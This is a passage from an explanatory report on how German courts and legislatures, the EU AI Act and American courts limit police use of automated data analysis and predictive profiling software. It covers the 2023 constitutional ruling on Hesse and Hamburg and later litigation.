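Hesse and Hamburg had placed almost no limits on data or methods, so the strictest standard applied, and their laws fell well short of it. The laws let police analyze data in "justified individual cases" to prevent serious crimes. Hesse explained that in practice its officers began with a crime that had probably happened and asked whether the same kind of crime was likely to follow. The judges saw some value in this but found that, for certain kinds of crime, police assumed more would always follow.

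Both states argued that their police did not use the full powers the law gave them. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to exclude self-learning software. The Federal Constitutional Court judged the laws by what they permitted, including what future technology would make possible. In the Norfolk case, by contrast, Judge Davis declined to rule on camera networks that did not yet exist. His approach avoids speculation, but the German one lets a court act before a city builds a system and comes to depend on it.

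The court voided Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep using its own until September 30, 2023, under interim conditions. Police could analyze data only if they had specific facts supporting the suspicion of a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. They had to explain each analysis in writing and could not use data from phone taps, home surveillance, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive sources.

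The ruling covered only precautionary analysis, because the complainants had not adequately explained how the other powers might violate their rights. For the same reason, the judges did not decide whether the laws contained enough procedural safeguards for artificial intelligence. Analysis in response to a specific danger, roughly 2,000 cases a year, continued as before. State law also required police to label data by how they had obtained it, to keep sensitive information from being used for other purposes, but every speaker at the hearing who addressed the point agreed that police were not labeling it.

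### German laws since 2023

The ruling set out what a constitutional law would require, and many legislators tried to write one. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of new federal and state legislation. Police in four of Germany's sixteen states now analyze data with Palantir's software, according to Kurz's interview *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026).

After Hesse revised its law, Tobias Singelnstein, a law professor who had represented complainants in the first case, filed a new complaint on June 21, 2024. *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Singelnstein 2024) sets out the provisions it challenges. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin organization that brings test cases on civil rights, supports the litigation and has also filed a complaint against Bavaria's law (GFF, *Verfassungsbeschwerde Art. 61a BayPAG*, 2025). Hesse's law was still before the court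 on December 1, 2026. A third complaint, against North Rhine-Westphalia, ended without a ruling because the state changed its law early in 2026. American plaintiffs also risk getting no ruling when a police department drops a program during a lawsuit, as Pasco's sheriff did.

In its submission to the court on the Hesse case, the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, criticizes the revised law's open-ended methods and vague wording and questions whether outsiders can audit the software (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*). GFF adds that the analysis repeats errors in police data, so people whom police already treat unfairly are likely to become targets more often.

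Other critics think legislators have mostly ignored the court's advice. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers make so little use of the simplest limit, restricting the databases that feed the software. In a *Stellungnahme* on a Berlin bill, an expert complains that legislatures leave judges to develop security law and then copy the judges' limits into the next statute. Legislatures have an obvious reason to do this, since each limit makes the software less useful to the police who asked for it, and if a statute goes too far, the courts strike down only the excess, several years later.

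Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, would go beyond the 2023 ruling. He argues that merging police records into one permanent pool is a serious intrusion even before any analysis, and that the new laws are unconstitutional because they set no storage limits for the pool. In *Scholl*, Chicago drivers are making a similar argument about stored plate readings. The argument is more likely to succeed in Germany, where the right covers each new use of data, although the court has not yet adopted it.

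The federal government wants similar powers. Its draft changes to the code of criminal procedure would allow biometric searches and automated data analysis. Brüning (*Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, 2026) objects that the thresholds are too low and that police would not need a judge's approval. She also warns that the technology would increasingly determine which patterns count as suspicious. Other drafts cover the federal police forces. Rohrbach (*Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, 2026) finds that they leave discrimination, human control and legal remedies unresolved. The federal powers were still only planned on October 20, 2026, according to a parliamentary news item (Deutscher Bundestag, *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, 2026).

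Legislation for the intelligence agencies is further along. In November 2026 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed a reform that gives them new powers to use AI. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) argue in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende"?* that lawmakers used the urgency of the security situation to avoid established legal requirements. They also object that the reform sets different limits for the foreign and domestic agencies, although the domestic agency should be more strictly controlled.

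### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

Legislators have gone further than either court in one respect. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based "solely" on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act borrows this definition from EU data protection law.

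The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". A detective who has a witness and a fingerprint may use AI to help weigh the evidence against a suspect. The law firm CMS's summary, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, lists other uses outside the ban, including predictions about places, companies and administrative offenses. Supporting systems count as high-risk, which means the Act regulates them but does not forbid them. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, concludes that German police analysis tools will regularly be high-risk.

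Chicago's Strategic Subject List would probably have violated the ban. It produced a risk score from past records, like the systems that the law firm Freshfields describes in its account of the Commission's guidelines. Officers could visit people on the list when nothing linked them to a new crime. The city could have answered that arrests are verifiable facts, but an arrest three years ago is not a fact about a new crime. Pasco's list might have escaped the ban, even though a family visited at night would have experienced the same thing, because analysts could add up its points by hand and a scoring sheet is probably not an AI system.

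The alert about the home-care worker is a closer case. The program evaluated her from her movements alone, and no human had any facts about a crime. But the word "solely" weakens the ban, because a police department could add another input, such as an old conviction or a tip about the road she uses, and claim that the score no longer rested on profiling alone. It could also argue that the program detects drug runs in progress and does not predict offenses. If regulators accept such arguments easily, the ban will cover only the crudest systems.

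It is not yet clear how strictly the AI Act's prohibition will be read. It took effect on February 2, 2025, and became enforceable six months later. Around February 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under any of the Act's prohibitions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, do not settle the question, because they are not binding and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

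### Degrees of intrusion instead of a threshold

An American judge who thinks license-plate software is somewhat intrusive must either rule that using it is not a search, which leaves it without constitutional limits, or rule that it is, which comes close to banning it. European courts can instead impose conditions, such as restricting the databases, requiring human review or demanding a written reason.

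The European courts' approach also avoids some of the counting that Kerr criticized in the mosaic theory, because a German court treats combining the sources as part of the intrusion. But uncertainty remains, because the Federal Constitutional Court listed more than a dozen factors that make an analysis more or less serious without saying which combinations move it from one level to the next. Legislatures have to resolve this uncertainty when they write the law, while under the mosaic theory a patrol officer might have to resolve it on the road.

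German police also need a statute before they can use such software, whereas an American police department can often start using it once it has a contract with a vendor. People can sometimes challenge that statute directly. In Kurz's interview, Franziska Görlitz of GFF explains that they can do so when the measures are secret, because those affected may never find out about them. Complainants need only show that police are reasonably likely to use their data. The American residents who sued over aerial and license plate surveillance could not challenge a statute this way and had to persuade a judge that the recording itself was a search.

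Weighing the intrusion does not always produce a better result for the individual. The CJEU accepted the screening, without suspicion, of everyone who flies into or out of the EU, even though at least five out of six matches were wrong. But Judge Hill suppressed the evidence against Melisa Kyle because one deputy had looked up a month of her travel without a reason. Neither European ruling dealt with evidence in a criminal trial, and both left it to governments to meet the conditions. Germany's experience since 2023 suggests that this can take years. Hesse passed its first law in June 2018, the court found it unconstitutional in February 2023, and the complaint against its replacement was still pending in December 2026, after more than two years.
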